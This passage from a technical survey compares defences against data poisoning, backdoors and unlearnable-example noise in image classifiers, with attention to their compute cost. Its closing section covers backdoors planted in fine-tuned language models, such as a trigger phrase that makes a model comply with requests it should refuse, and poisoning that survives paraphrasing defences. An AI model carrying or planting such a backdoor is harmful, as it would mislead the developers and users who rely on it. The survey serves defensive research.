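They publish no training times, which is typical. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never report computational cost or test their defences against an attacker who knows them.

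Newer attacks cast some doubt on the favourable results. The backdoor in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, which adversarial training should in principle resist. Adversarial training made models of three network architectures much more robust to PGD but didn't lower the backdoor's success.

Measuring attack success with only the original trigger may also miss other patterns that activate the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) applied repair methods that reduced the original trigger's success to chance, then found other patterns that still activated the backdoor more than 90% of the time. Some of these patterns were found with PGD, the search that adversarial training uses, so a model trained against PGD might resist them better. The experiments covered only repairs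 to trained models, and neither adversarial training nor CutMix has been tested in the same way.

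## Defending when every training image is perturbed

Targeted poisons and backdoors usually affect a small share of the data, so a model can still learn most of its task from clean images. Availability poisoning may leave no clean images. Adversarial training recovers most of the lost accuracy, and a mathematical argument supports it, but some augmentations recover about as much with far less computation. Each defence handles some perturbations badly.

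### How a perturbation becomes a shortcut

The simplest attack needs no optimisation. The attacker draws one faint random pattern for each class and adds it to every picture in that class. Tao and colleagues report that this takes about six seconds for CIFAR-10. With the perturbation bounded at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the result classified 10.1% of clean test images correctly, which is no better than guessing. An older attack, which trains a separate network to produce the noise, took about five days and reduced accuracy to 15.8%.

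The model learns the pattern as a shortcut because it predicts the label perfectly and is much easier to learn than the shapes of dogs and ships. The loss then falls almost to zero, which leaves little gradient for learning anything else. Clean test images don't contain the pattern, so the model has no basis for classifying them. Zhu and colleagues found that a linear classifier could correctly label 49,963 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once they carried such patterns. A linear classifier correctly labels about 47% of the clean images.

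The model learns some real features at first. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, found that accuracy on clean images rose for about three passes through the perturbed data, then fell sharply while training accuracy rose rapidly.

Error-maximising noise instead teaches the model to associate the features of one class with the label of another. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) ran 250 PGD steps against a model trained on clean data, so that a picture of a dog might gain faint features that networks associate with cats while keeping the label "dog". A new model trained on these pictures then classified clean pictures of cats as dogs. Its accuracy was 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. When Fowl and colleagues gave each picture the label that matched its added features, accuracy rose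 to about 76%, so those features evidently carry real information about the class.

Both kinds of noise need to cover nearly the whole dataset to work. In Dang, Hu and colleagues' tests, error-minimising noise on every image cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92% to 20%, but noise on 80% of the images cut it only to 84%. Perturbed images are mostly useless rather than harmful. Fowl and colleagues got 87.9% accuracy by training on 10,000 clean images alone and 88.2% after adding 40,000 perturbed ones. A developer who can obtain a modest clean dataset may therefore not need a special defence.

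### When the "attacker" owns the pictures

As in the selfie example, the person adding the noise often owns the pictures and doesn't want anyone to train on them. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* calls the developer the "unauthorized user", and some researchers call the methods below attacks, not defences. A developer who uses these methods may be overriding the owner's wishes.

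There can also be legal consequences. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites pending lawsuits over scraped pictures and the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to honour machine-readable copyright reservations. A dataset full of faint noise suggests that the owners object, though it is not clear that the noise counts as such a reservation.

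A developer can check whether a dataset has been perturbed before choosing a defence. Zhu and colleagues train a two-layer network on the data and treat the dataset as suspect if training accuracy exceeds 70%. The network reached 57% on clean CIFAR-10 and at least 97% on six perturbed versions. The test takes very little computation compared with training a full model, and it lets the developer ask for permission or leave the data out.

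### Why adversarial training limits the damage

Adversarial training lowers the average adversarial loss on the perturbed images, and by the inequality of Tao and colleagues, the average loss on the clean images can't exceed that loss. The inequality holds for any classifier and any distance measure, provided that the attacker and the defender use the same measure, the defence bound is large enough, and the attacker doesn't change the labels.

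The theorem uses the highest loss anywhere within the bound, but PGD finds only a high value, so a weak search can give an adversarial loss below the clean loss. The theorem also concerns the whole data distribution, whereas the developer trains on a finite sample, so low loss on the training images must still generalise to new ones. Finally, the argument gives an upper limit on the clean loss, but training may not be able to lower that limit very far.

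In the experiments, it usually fell far enough. The table gives clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with both bounds at 8/255. "Helpful" noise, such as error-minimising noise, makes the correct answer easier to predict. Friendly adversarial training stops each search soon after the model misclassifies the image.

| Noise in the training data | Ordinary training (%) | Random noise added (%) | PGD training (%) | Friendly adversarial training (%) |
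|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 87.4 |
| From a trained noise-making network | 15.8 | 17.1 | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| Adversarial, per image | 15.7 | 17.3 | 84.2 | 86.1 |
| Helpful, per image | 61.4 | 63.4 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial, per class | 9.4 | 10.5 | 86.4 | 84.4 |
| Helpful, per class | 13.6 | 14.4 | 83.2 | 84.2 |
| Random, per class | 10.1 | 27.6 | 84.6 | 87.8 |

PGD training did about as well on the perturbed data as on clean data. The remaining gap to 94.6% is almost entirely the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses. Friendly adversarial training beat full PGD on five of the six kinds of noise, so the defence doesn't depend on running every search to completion. Random noise within the same bound gave little protection, which suggests that the search itself matters.

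### What adversarial training costs in accuracy

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about nine points, and the drop can be much larger on harder datasets. Fowl and colleagues cite figures from a public code library in which adversarial training on clean ImageNet lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13% to 47.91%. They expect perturbed data to lower it further. A smaller bound would reduce accuracy less (Wong and colleagues' single-step models had 61% accuracy with a bound of 2/255), but that bound might be smaller than the attacker's.

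Even on CIFAR-10, adversarial training on perturbed images gave barely higher accuracy than ordinary training on a much smaller clean dataset. Adversarial training on 50,000 images with Fowl and colleagues' noise reached 83.0%, while ordinary training on 5,000 clean images reached 82.3% with a small fraction of the computation. Tao and colleagues also found that adding clean images improved both ordinary and adversarial training, so a developer can combine clean data with adversarial training. They warn that adversarial training may widen differences in accuracy between groups.

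### When the bound is too small

The defender's bound can be somewhat smaller than the attacker's, and Zhu and colleagues prove limits on how much smaller. Suppose the attacker shifts each pixel value by η + γ in a pattern fixed for each class, and the defender's bound is η. The defender's search can undo at most η of each shift, so γ remains. If a linear classifier can separate the classes using a pattern of size γ, adversarial training does not remove the shortcut.

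On CIFAR-10, a pattern of size 8/255 is enough, so a defence with a bound of 8/255 can fail against noise of 16/255, as earlier researchers had observed. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for images with enough pixels, some pattern of at most four times the defender's bound always survives. In their tests with error-minimising noise of 8/255, a defence bound of 2/255 left accuracy at 10%, and 3/255 raised it only to 19%.

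### Noise aimed at adversarially trained models

An attacker can also do damage without exceeding the defender's bound. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, introduced an attack called EntF ("entangled features"). With the attacker's and defender's bounds both at 8/255, EntF lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 points, about as much as discarding 83% of the training data would. Earlier attacks did about a seventh as much damage.

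EntF makes the classes overlap. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. One pushes each image away from the centre of its own class in the model's feature space, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. If two images from different classes have similar features, a search around either one can probably reach points that look like the other's class. The adversarial loss then stays high whatever the model learns, so the theorem's limit on the clean loss is still correct but not much use.

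EntF is a poor attack against ordinary training. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training on EntF data gave 83.1% accuracy and adversarial training only 73.6%, so using the defence was worse than not using it. Strong augmentation alone (random resizing, colour changes and greyscale) gave 90.8%. Wen and colleagues say that an attacker can combine EntF with other noise to damage both normally and adversarially trained models.

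*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) concerns perturbations that reduce the robustness of adversarially trained models, which is a further problem for developers who also need resistance to test-time attacks.

### Augmentations that remove the shortcut

The augmentations that worked fairly well against backdoor patches do badly when every image is perturbed. Against Fowl and colleagues' noise, mixup gave 15.9% accuracy, CutMix 10.1% and cutout 8.1%, even though the attacker hadn't planned for any of them. This makes sense if the model is learning a shortcut, because the noise covers the whole picture and cutting out part of it leaves most of the noise in place. Mixup weakens the noise and the label together, as it does with a patch on every picture in a class.

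Image Shortcut Squeezing, which Liu, Zhao and Larson introduced in 2023, degrades the whole image instead. It uses three simple operations:

- Greyscale conversion removes patterns that depend on colour.
- JPEG compression discards fine detail, where much of the noise is.
- Reducing the bit depth rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, so most small changes disappear.

The developer can process the dataset once and then train as usual, so each update takes no extra compute.

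UEraser, from Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), makes several distorted copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which is also how MaxUp selects copies. A copy on which the shortcut still works has a low loss, so the selection favours copies in which the distortion has disrupted the shortcut. One of UEraser's three augmentations lays cloud-like random patterns over the image, another shuffles the colour channels, and the third applies a randomly chosen standard distortion.

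Zhu and colleagues tested both methods alongside adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table gives clean accuracy. Block noise gives each class a pattern of 16 uniform regions, and robust noise is designed to survive adversarial training. Autoregressive noise uses a simple rule to generate each pixel's noise from its neighbours. NTGA and TUE are other kinds of optimised noise.

| Noise | No defence (%) | Adversarial training (%) | UEraser (%) | Image Shortcut Squeezing (%) |
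|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 19.9 | 85.8 | 82.7 | 67.1 |
| Error-minimising | 10.1 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 85.2 |
| Error-maximising | 7.2 | 84.8 | 47.5 | 84.4 |
| Robust | 25.3 | 81.1 | 78.4 | 83.8 |
| NTGA | 11.2 | 84.2 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| Autoregressive | 17.2 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 85.1 |
| TUE | 10.0 | 83.9 | 76.0 | 84.3 |
| EntF | 83.1 | 73.6 | 87.4 | 77.0 |

Leaving EntF aside, Image Shortcut Squeezing beat adversarial training or came within half a point of it on every kind of noise except block noise. This is the strongest result for augmentation in the table, given that the method adds almost no computation. Block noise may survive because JPEG compresses images in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and preserves the average of each block well. Dividing a CIFAR-10 image into sixteen equal squares gives regions of exactly that size.

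UEraser is weakest against error-maximising noise, but how weak is uncertain. Dang, Hu and colleagues got 51% accuracy with a ResNet-18 on this type of noise. A 2026 study got 88% on a version that steers each class towards one particular wrong class. The two studies used different training settings, and the noise may have differed too.

### Measured training times

Dang, Hu and colleagues also timed UEraser and adversarial training. The table averages their results over six network architectures on CIFAR-10.

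| Noise | Ordinary training (%) | UEraser (%) | Adversarial training, bound 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 21.5 | 84.6 | 78.7 |
| Robust | 27.5 | 68.8 | 43.6 |
| Synthetic, per class | 16.5 | 82.6 | 50.9 |
| One pixel per image | 22.4 | 65.6 | 30.5 |
| Error-maximising | 12.5 | 50.8 | 65.7 |
| Autoregressive | 18.1 | 74.2 | 49.2 |
| Helpful | 13.6 | 61.2 | 14.5 |
| **Average hours per run** | 0.75 | 1.60 | 5.21 |

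UEraser took 2.1 times as long as ordinary training, while adversarial training took 6.9 times as long. UEraser was also more accurate on every kind of noise except one.

The times are informative, but the accuracy comparison is unfair to adversarial training. The defender's bound was 4/255, while four of the seven kinds of noise had a bound of 8/255. The one-pixel attack makes a large change to a single pixel, which no small bound covers. The last two kinds of noise had a limit of 1 on their Euclidean length, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise of that length changes each value by 4.6/255 when spread equally over all 3,072 values, which still exceeds the defender's bound. If the attacks used their full allowance, none of the seven tests met the conditions of Tao and colleagues' theorem. The baseline was also weak because adversarial training reached only 44% on clean data with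 one of the six architectures.

### Counting UEraser's total

Running each method for the same number of passes understates how much compute UEraser needs. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) point out in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* that UEraser increases training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 30 passes to 200.

As with MaxUp, an update with m candidates per image takes (m + 3)F, where F is the compute for one forward pass. Dang, Sura and Xiong run this selection only for the first 50 passes over the training data and use a single random distortion for the other 150. The table assumes five candidates and gives compute in units of F per minibatch, summed over all passes over the data. The shortest times assume unlimited processors, 391 updates per pass over the data and 20 milliseconds for a forward-backward pair, as in the earlier examples.

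| Training | Passes | Total compute | Multiple of 30 ordinary passes | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 90 | 1.0 | 4 min |
| Ordinary | 200 | 600 | 6.7 | 26 min |
| UEraser, selection in first 50 passes | 200 | 850 | 9.4 | 29 min |
| UEraser, selection in every pass | 200 | 1,600 | 17.8 | 39 min |
| PGD, 10 steps | 30 | 690 | 7.7 | 43 min |
| PGD, 10 steps | 200 | 4,600 | 51.1 | 4.8 h |

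When both train for 200 passes, UEraser needs between a fifth and a third of the compute of ten-step PGD. But a 30-pass PGD run needs less compute than either version of UEraser, and most of UEraser's compute comes from the extra passes rather than the candidates. Short adversarial training is plausible because Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy with 10 passes of seven-step PGD, although they used clean data. UEraser still has the advantage in waiting time when processors are plentiful, because its candidates can run in parallel.

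The measured ratio of 2.1 fits these counts. Over equal numbers of passes, UEraser should take 1.4 times as much compute as ordinary training if it uses selection only in the first 50 passes, and 2.7 times as much if it uses selection throughout.

### Searching for augmentations with gradients

Dang, Sura and Xiong tried to replace UEraser's hand-picked augmentations with an automatic search. They train a stand-in model on the perturbed data until it has learned the shortcut. They then look for combinations of up to 18 standard distortions that most increase this model's loss, with penalties for changing the picture too much. To make the choice differentiable, the search applies every distortion at each stage, takes a weighted average of the results, and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent.

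On error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 reached 80.0% accuracy when trained with distortions chosen by gradient search, compared with 77.29% when they were sampled at random from the same set. The advantage disappeared on a ResNet-50 (83.1% with gradient search and 83.2% with random sampling) and a MobileNetV2 (76.9% and 76.8%). The researchers had also used a ResNet-18 as the stand-in model.

Gradient search also transferred badly to other kinds of noise. With the same distortions, it did worse than random sampling on three of them in the ResNet-18 results. SEP generates noise using several versions of a model saved during training, while DeepConfuse trains a network to generate it.

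| Noise | Gradient search (%) | Random sampling (%) | UEraser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising (used in the search) | 80.0 | 77.3 | 83.9 |
| Autoregressive | 22.1 | 48.0 | 89.4 |
| NTGA | 55.0 | 80.3 | 90.2 |
| SEP | 78.1 | 70.8 | 89.7 |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 80.0 | 77.3 | 88.4 |
| DeepConfuse | 70.3 | 90.4 | 89.7 |

Each search method's scores on class-targeted noise are identical to its scores on error-minimising noise, which may be a copying error. Repeating the search on NTGA data raised the ResNet-18's accuracy on that data from 55.0% to 85.9%. Gradient search then beat random sampling by 5.6 to 16.8 points on all three networks, but still scored below UEraser. A developer would therefore need a new search for each kind of noise, and UEraser's three fixed augmentations would still usually do better.

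The order of UEraser's augmentations matters. On error-minimising noise, accuracy was 69% with a poor ordering and 84% with the best one. Selecting the worst copy seems to matter even more. When Dang, Sura and Xiong trained with the distortions they had found but without that selection, accuracy stayed near 25%.

The paper gives no running time for the search, but the settings allow a rough estimate of its compute. One search makes ten passes over 5,000 images, equivalent to one pass through CIFAR-10. Choosing the settings took 32 searches (four sets of distortions, two sequence lengths and four trials of each). At about 2F per step for the stand-in model, the searches take 64 units on the scale above, not counting the distortions themselves or the network that measures changes to the picture. Training the stand-in model takes much more, up to 600 units if it also needs 200 passes. With the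 final training run, the total could reach about 1,500 units, compared with 850 for UEraser.

### Noise built to survive the defence

Owners can design noise with these defences in mind. Image Shortcut Squeezing is easy to design against because it uses only three known operations. An owner can, for example, optimise the noise on greyscale copies so that it doesn't depend on colour. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list ARMOR (2026) as noise designed to withstand data augmentation, whereas several related methods are designed to withstand adversarial training. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* also describes hiding a faint second picture in each image, because its larger shapes survive augmentation better than fine noise does.

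Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that owners can't change the noise once they have released a picture, while a developer can use defences developed later. With a few hundred clean, labelled test images, the developer can try Image Shortcut Squeezing first, since it adds almost no computation, and move on to UEraser or adversarial training only if accuracy stays low. Test images held out from the perturbed dataset won't work for this, because they contain the same shortcut. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, undefended models scored nearly 100% on such images and 10% to 15% on clean ones.

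## Choosing a defence for a given compute budget

No defence works against every kind of poison, so a developer should think about the likely attacker before counting operations. The choice then takes five steps:

1. Name the likely poison, given who can alter the data and what they would gain.
2. For each defence that works against it, count the operations and the forward-backward pairs that must run in sequence, over the whole run and not just one update.
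3. Find out whether operations or elapsed time will run out first.
4. Test the remaining candidates against an attacker who knows the defence.
5. Compare them at equal compute, which means asking what else the heavier defence's compute would pay for.

For image classifiers, the table gives a starting point for the first two steps. The multiples are relative to ordinary training with the same number of passes.

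| Likely poison | Try first | Compute | Heavier option | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Dropping isolated images (EPIC) | 1.5 | Simulated poisons | 10 to 16 |
| Backdoor patch | CutMix | 1.0 | CutMix and PatchSearch | about 2 |
| Faint backdoor over the whole picture | – | – | Ten-step PGD | 7.7 |
| Noise on every image | Image Shortcut Squeezing | 1.0 | Ten-step PGD | 7.7 |

The third row has no low-compute option because nobody seems to have tested single-step adversarial training against backdoors. A developer who doesn't know which attack to expect can still use CutMix, since it adds almost no compute and usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

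### Operations or elapsed time

The largest speedup that extra cards can provide is a run's time on one card divided by its minimum time on unlimited cards. If ten-step PGD takes four hours on one card and has a minimum of 57 minutes, as in the earlier example, extra cards can make it at most about four times as fast. More cards therefore can't get the model ready in half an hour, but cutting the attack to three steps lowers the minimum to 21 minutes.

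A developer with many idle processors and a deadline should consider defences whose extra work can run in parallel, such as MaxUp. If the developer pays by the GPU-hour and is not in a hurry, they should compare defences by their total number of operations and ignore how many must run in sequence.

### How many trials a fair test needs

If an attack succeeds with probability p, the success rate measured over n independent trials has a standard error of

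$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an attack succeeds in 2 of 20 trials, the standard error of the 10% success rate is 6.7 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a good defence from a mediocre one.

An attack that fails in all 20 trials may still be a threat, because an attack with a true success rate of 14% fails 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. (The 17% limit given earlier for simulated poisons uses a stricter cut-off of 2.5%.) To rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 trials without a success, and to rule out 1%, 299. Reliably telling a 10% rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 trials per defence. Running both defences on the same poisoned datasets reduces this number somewhat, because both then face the same easy and hard targets.

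Testing a backdoored model on thousands of pictures with the trigger shows how often the attack succeeds on that model, but not how much the result varies between training runs. In their review of backdoor defences, Abad and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 ten times with each defence, under the same attack. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them.

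### What the test costs

Each trial of a targeted attack needs a freshly poisoned dataset and a newly trained model, so testing multiplies the compute a defence needs. An adaptive attacker also needs a defended model to craft the poisons on. The table shows the testing time in hours for a defence that takes 16 times as long as ordinary training, as simulated poisons did on an older card, and for one that adds no time. The figures assume that an ordinary run takes 15.8 minutes and exclude the time spent crafting poisons.

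| Test | Ordinary runs, defence at 16× | Hours on one card | Ordinary runs, defence at 1× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trials, ordinary attacker | 320 | 84 | 20 |
| 20 trials, adaptive attacker with one shared model | 336 | 88 | 21 |
| 20 trials, adaptive attacker with a new model each time | 640 | 169 | 40 |
| 59 trials, adaptive attacker with a new model each time | 1,888 | 497 | 118 |

Running the most thorough test of the heavy defence 20 times takes 40 times as much compute as the one defended run the developer wants. The same 640 runs would allow 320 adaptive trials of a light defence like CutMix, which would reduce the standard error at a 10% success rate to 1.7 percentage points. A light defence therefore takes less compute to use, and the developer can measure its effectiveness more precisely from the same number of runs.

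Sharing one attacker's model between trials nearly halves the compute needed, but any quirks of that model then affect every trial. Stopping early is also worthwhile. If four of the first five attacks succeed, the developer can drop the defence without running the other 15. Shortening the training runs is riskier, because undefended models become easier to poison as training goes on.

### What published tests leave out

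Published results can replace only some of this testing. Of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 5% report execution time and 73% test only on MNIST or CIFAR-10. About 58% consider an attacker who knows the defence, which is more than the review's introduction suggests.

Experiments by Abad and colleagues suggest that results on small datasets predict results on larger ones poorly. Metasift, which filters the data before training, kept about 71% clean accuracy on ImageNet with under 1% attack success, and no other defence they tried did well there. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 12.6% even without poisoning. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so tuning might have helped, but a developer who doesn't know the attack has little basis for tuning.

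The experiments that finished took more than 170 days of computing in total, or about an hour and a half each. Three defences failed to finish within ten hours in some settings. The review's 16 defences don't include adversarial training, mixup or CutMix, so its results can't be used to rank the methods in the table above. Its advice still applies to them. It recommends timing the defence against undefended training on identical hardware, repeating the runs, and measuring clean accuracy with no attack present.

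### Ways to get the timing wrong

A difference in the number of passes is the easiest to overlook, as with UEraser's longer schedule. A comparison should cover the whole run each method needs to reach its reported accuracy.

Underused hardware also distorts the ratio, because fixed overheads then determine the running time. The developer should choose a batch size that keeps the GPU busy, or at least report GPU utilisation.

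Slow data loading can make a defence's training time look smaller relative to ordinary training than it would with fast loading. Suppose the card needs 20 milliseconds per forward-backward pair, but the disk takes 40 milliseconds to deliver each minibatch. Ordinary training then takes 40 milliseconds per update because it waits for the disk, while ten-step PGD takes 220 milliseconds and never waits. PGD therefore takes 5.5 times as long as ordinary training, whereas with fast loading it would take 11 times as long. Augmentation can look slower than it needs to be if the processor cores that distort the pictures can't keep up with the card. Adding cores fixes this without changing the defence.

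### Many small models and a vote

For the compute of ten-step PGD, a developer could train seven ordinary models. One way to use several models needs no more training compute than a single one, and it comes with a proof. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe it as follows:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends on that example alone. For images they use the sum of the pixel values.
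2. Divide the hash by k and use the remainder to assign the example to one of k groups.
3. Train a separate model on each group.
4. At test time, run all k models and return the class with the most votes.

Adding or removing an example changes only one group, so it can change only one model and one vote. If n<sub>c</sub> models vote for the winning class c, the prediction cannot change until the attacker has made more than

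$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or removals. The term 𝟙[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The division by two is there because a corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the rival. With 32 votes against 12, and a rival that wins ties, the certificate is 9.

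The proof holds for any content and label the attacker gives an example, so it covers patches as well as faint noise. Altering an existing picture counts as removing one and adding another, so a certificate of 9 covers four altered pictures. No certificate can exceed k/2.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The certified number is the largest that holds for at least half the test images, counting only those the vote classifies correctly.

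| Models, k | Certified additions or removals | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Accuracy of one model (%) | Minutes per model | Total card-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 70.2 | 56.4 | 1.49 | 75 |
| 250 | 5 | 55.7 | 35.2 | 0.58 | 145 |
| 1,000 | none | 44.5 | 23.2 | 0.30 | 300 |

If every model makes the same number of passes, the total number of operations doesn't depend on k, because each picture still goes through one model per pass. Card-minutes rise with k because each model takes a fixed time to start. The models don't need to communicate, so with 50 cards the whole job takes about a minute and a half. I know of no other defence in this literature with a shorter waiting time than ordinary training.

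Voting with k models adds compute at prediction time, because each prediction takes k forward passes. A 200-epoch training run on CIFAR-10 processes 10 million images, counting repeats. Ten-step PGD adds the equivalent of 20 forward passes each time an image is processed, or 200 million in all. Voting with 50 models adds 49 forward passes per prediction, so its extra compute exceeds that of PGD after about four million predictions.

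The certificate also covers only four altered pictures, while the targeted attacks in the experiments above altered 500. The vote may well resist larger attacks in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them. A drop to 70% accuracy is a large loss for such a limited guarantee, although Levine and Feizi used a small, old network.

The guarantee is much larger if the attacker can change only labels, because the models can then share features learned from all the pictures without their labels. With 1,000 models, the predictions for half the test images withstand 392 false labels, and accuracy is 89%. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) builds on this work. For general poisoning, *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* gives each model more data by letting the groups overlap,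 which requires training on each example several times.

### Energy

Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, made a rare measurement of the energy used by Deep Partition Aggregation. They trained ResNet-32 models on CIFAR-10 on desktop computers and recorded the power drawn. Training 500 models took over 200 watt-hours more than training 15, an increase of just over 10%, which implies a total of roughly 2 kilowatt-hours. This small increase fits the operation count, and the extra energy went on starting 485 more models. Accuracy was about 80% with 15 models and about 50% with 500.

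Varying the share of poisoned data from 5% to 40% had no clear effect on energy use, which makes sense because the procedure treats every example the same way.

Losada and colleagues report energy use only for this defence, so their figures can't show how much more it uses than undefended training. No one seems to have published measurements comparing the energy use of adversarial training and augmentation. A developer can make a rough estimate by multiplying power by running time. A card that draws a steady 250 watts would use about 0.07 kilowatt-hours for an ordinary run, 1.1 for one run with simulated poisons, and 42 for the 20-trial adaptive test. Small models can leave a card partly idle but still drawing power, so their energy use will follow elapsed time more closely than the number of operations.

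### An image classifier trained on scraped pictures

Suppose a developer has scraped 500,000 pictures in 100 classes, ordinary training takes 80 card-hours, and the budget is 400.

Nobody has looked at most of the images in the largest datasets. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how these datasets are built. LAION's 5.85 billion image-caption pairs come from web archives, and a model keeps the pairs in which the image and caption seem to match. The DINOv2 dataset starts from trusted images and adds similar ones from the web, for a total of 142 million. These filters check whether an image is relevant, so a poisoned image with a correct caption should pass.

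When the pictures come from thousands of owners, they are unlikely to all contain added noise, and a few protected selfies do little harm. Patches and targeted poisons are more plausible threats. Training with ten-step PGD would take about 610 card-hours and training on simulated poisons at least 800, so both exceed the budget regardless of how well they work.

Training with CutMix takes 80 card-hours. The developer can test it on a version of the task with a tenth of the pictures, which takes 8 card-hours per run. Twenty adaptive trials that share one attacker's model then take 168 card-hours, plus the time to craft the poisoned pictures. That leaves about 150 card-hours, enough to search the trained model for patches, remove the suspicious pictures and train once more. The small test would catch a defence that fails outright, but it is only a screen, because results carried over badly between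 datasets in the review by Abad and colleagues.

Running a detector once before training also adds little compute. Gupta and Passerone pass each picture through a pretrained network and apply a simple classifier to the resulting features. One forward pass per picture is negligible compared with 90 epochs of training. However, their classifier is trained on examples of known attacks, and they propose adding a new detector for each new attack.

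This plan is weak against a determined targeted attacker, because more than half of adaptive attacks got past CutMix. If one wrong answer could do serious damage, the developer should spend the money on a smaller set of pictures from known sources, or find the budget for simulated poisons.

### A fine-tuned language model

When a developer fine-tunes a language model on examples collected from users or contractors, the likely poison is a backdoor, such as a phrase that makes the model comply with requests it should refuse.

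An attacker may need very few poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, three times in each setting. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. In fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

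A developer therefore can't count on clean data to dilute the poison. The result is limited, though, because gibberish is a simple behaviour and the backdoors planted in pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning in the team's tests. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

One defence is to have another language model paraphrase every example before training, to try to remove the trigger or the harmful content. If F is the compute for a forward pass on one example, ordinary fine-tuning with E passes over the data takes 3EF per example. Paraphrasing is done only once and takes about 2F if the rewriter is as large as the model, with one F to read the example and one to write a new version of similar length. In adversarial training, a K-step attack on the embeddings takes 2KF in every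 pass, or 2KEF in total, which is K × E times as much as paraphrasing.

| Passes, E | Compute added by paraphrasing once | Compute added by eight attack steps per update | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 533% | 8 |
| 3 | 22% | 533% | 24 |
| 5 | 13% | 533% | 40 |

The two defences differ even more in waiting time. A model writes one token at a time, so a 512-token paraphrase takes about 512 forward passes in sequence, but all the examples can be paraphrased in parallel. Adversarial training with eight attack steps per update adds about 12,500 forward-backward pairs that must run in sequence, assuming 10,000 examples, batches of 32 and five epochs.

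Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, come closest to comparing the defences directly. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights for five passes over data containing one of five known backdoors. Their own method also gives the rewriter a few similar, harmless examples. CROW trains the model to keep its layers consistent under adversarial perturbations. CleanGen filters suspicious tokens while the model generates text and doesn't change training. Attack success is averaged over models and backdoors, and the times are for Llama-3.1-8B with one backdoor.

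| Defence | Rewriting (min) | Training (min) | Inference (min) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.38 | 0.30 | 74.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.43 | 5.70 | 0.30 | 41.0 |
| Rewriting with harmless examples | 1.13 | 5.05 | 0.30 | 30.7 |
| CROW | – | 8.85 | 0.30 | 68.6 |
| CleanGen | – | 4.38 | 29.28 | 49.0 |

Paraphrasing took 10% as long as ordinary training, close to the 13% in the count. Training on the paraphrases took 1.3 minutes longer than training on the originals, possibly because the paraphrases were longer, so the defence added more than 10% in total. CROW doubled the training time and barely helped. A single attack step would add about as much time, so this result is weak evidence about an eight-step search. CleanGen moves the extra compute to inference, so the developer has to run it for as long as the model is in use.

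Even the best rewriting method left almost a third of the attacks working, and these were existing backdoors that had not been designed to survive rewriting. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found poisoning that survived 11 data-level defences, including paraphrasing, and they recommend also auditing the trained model. Rewriting takes little compute and is worth doing, but a developer shouldn't rely on it alone.

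In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the developer deliberately poisons 1% of the training data as a defence. This also needs no search, and it reduces attack success to near zero for the backdoors tested.

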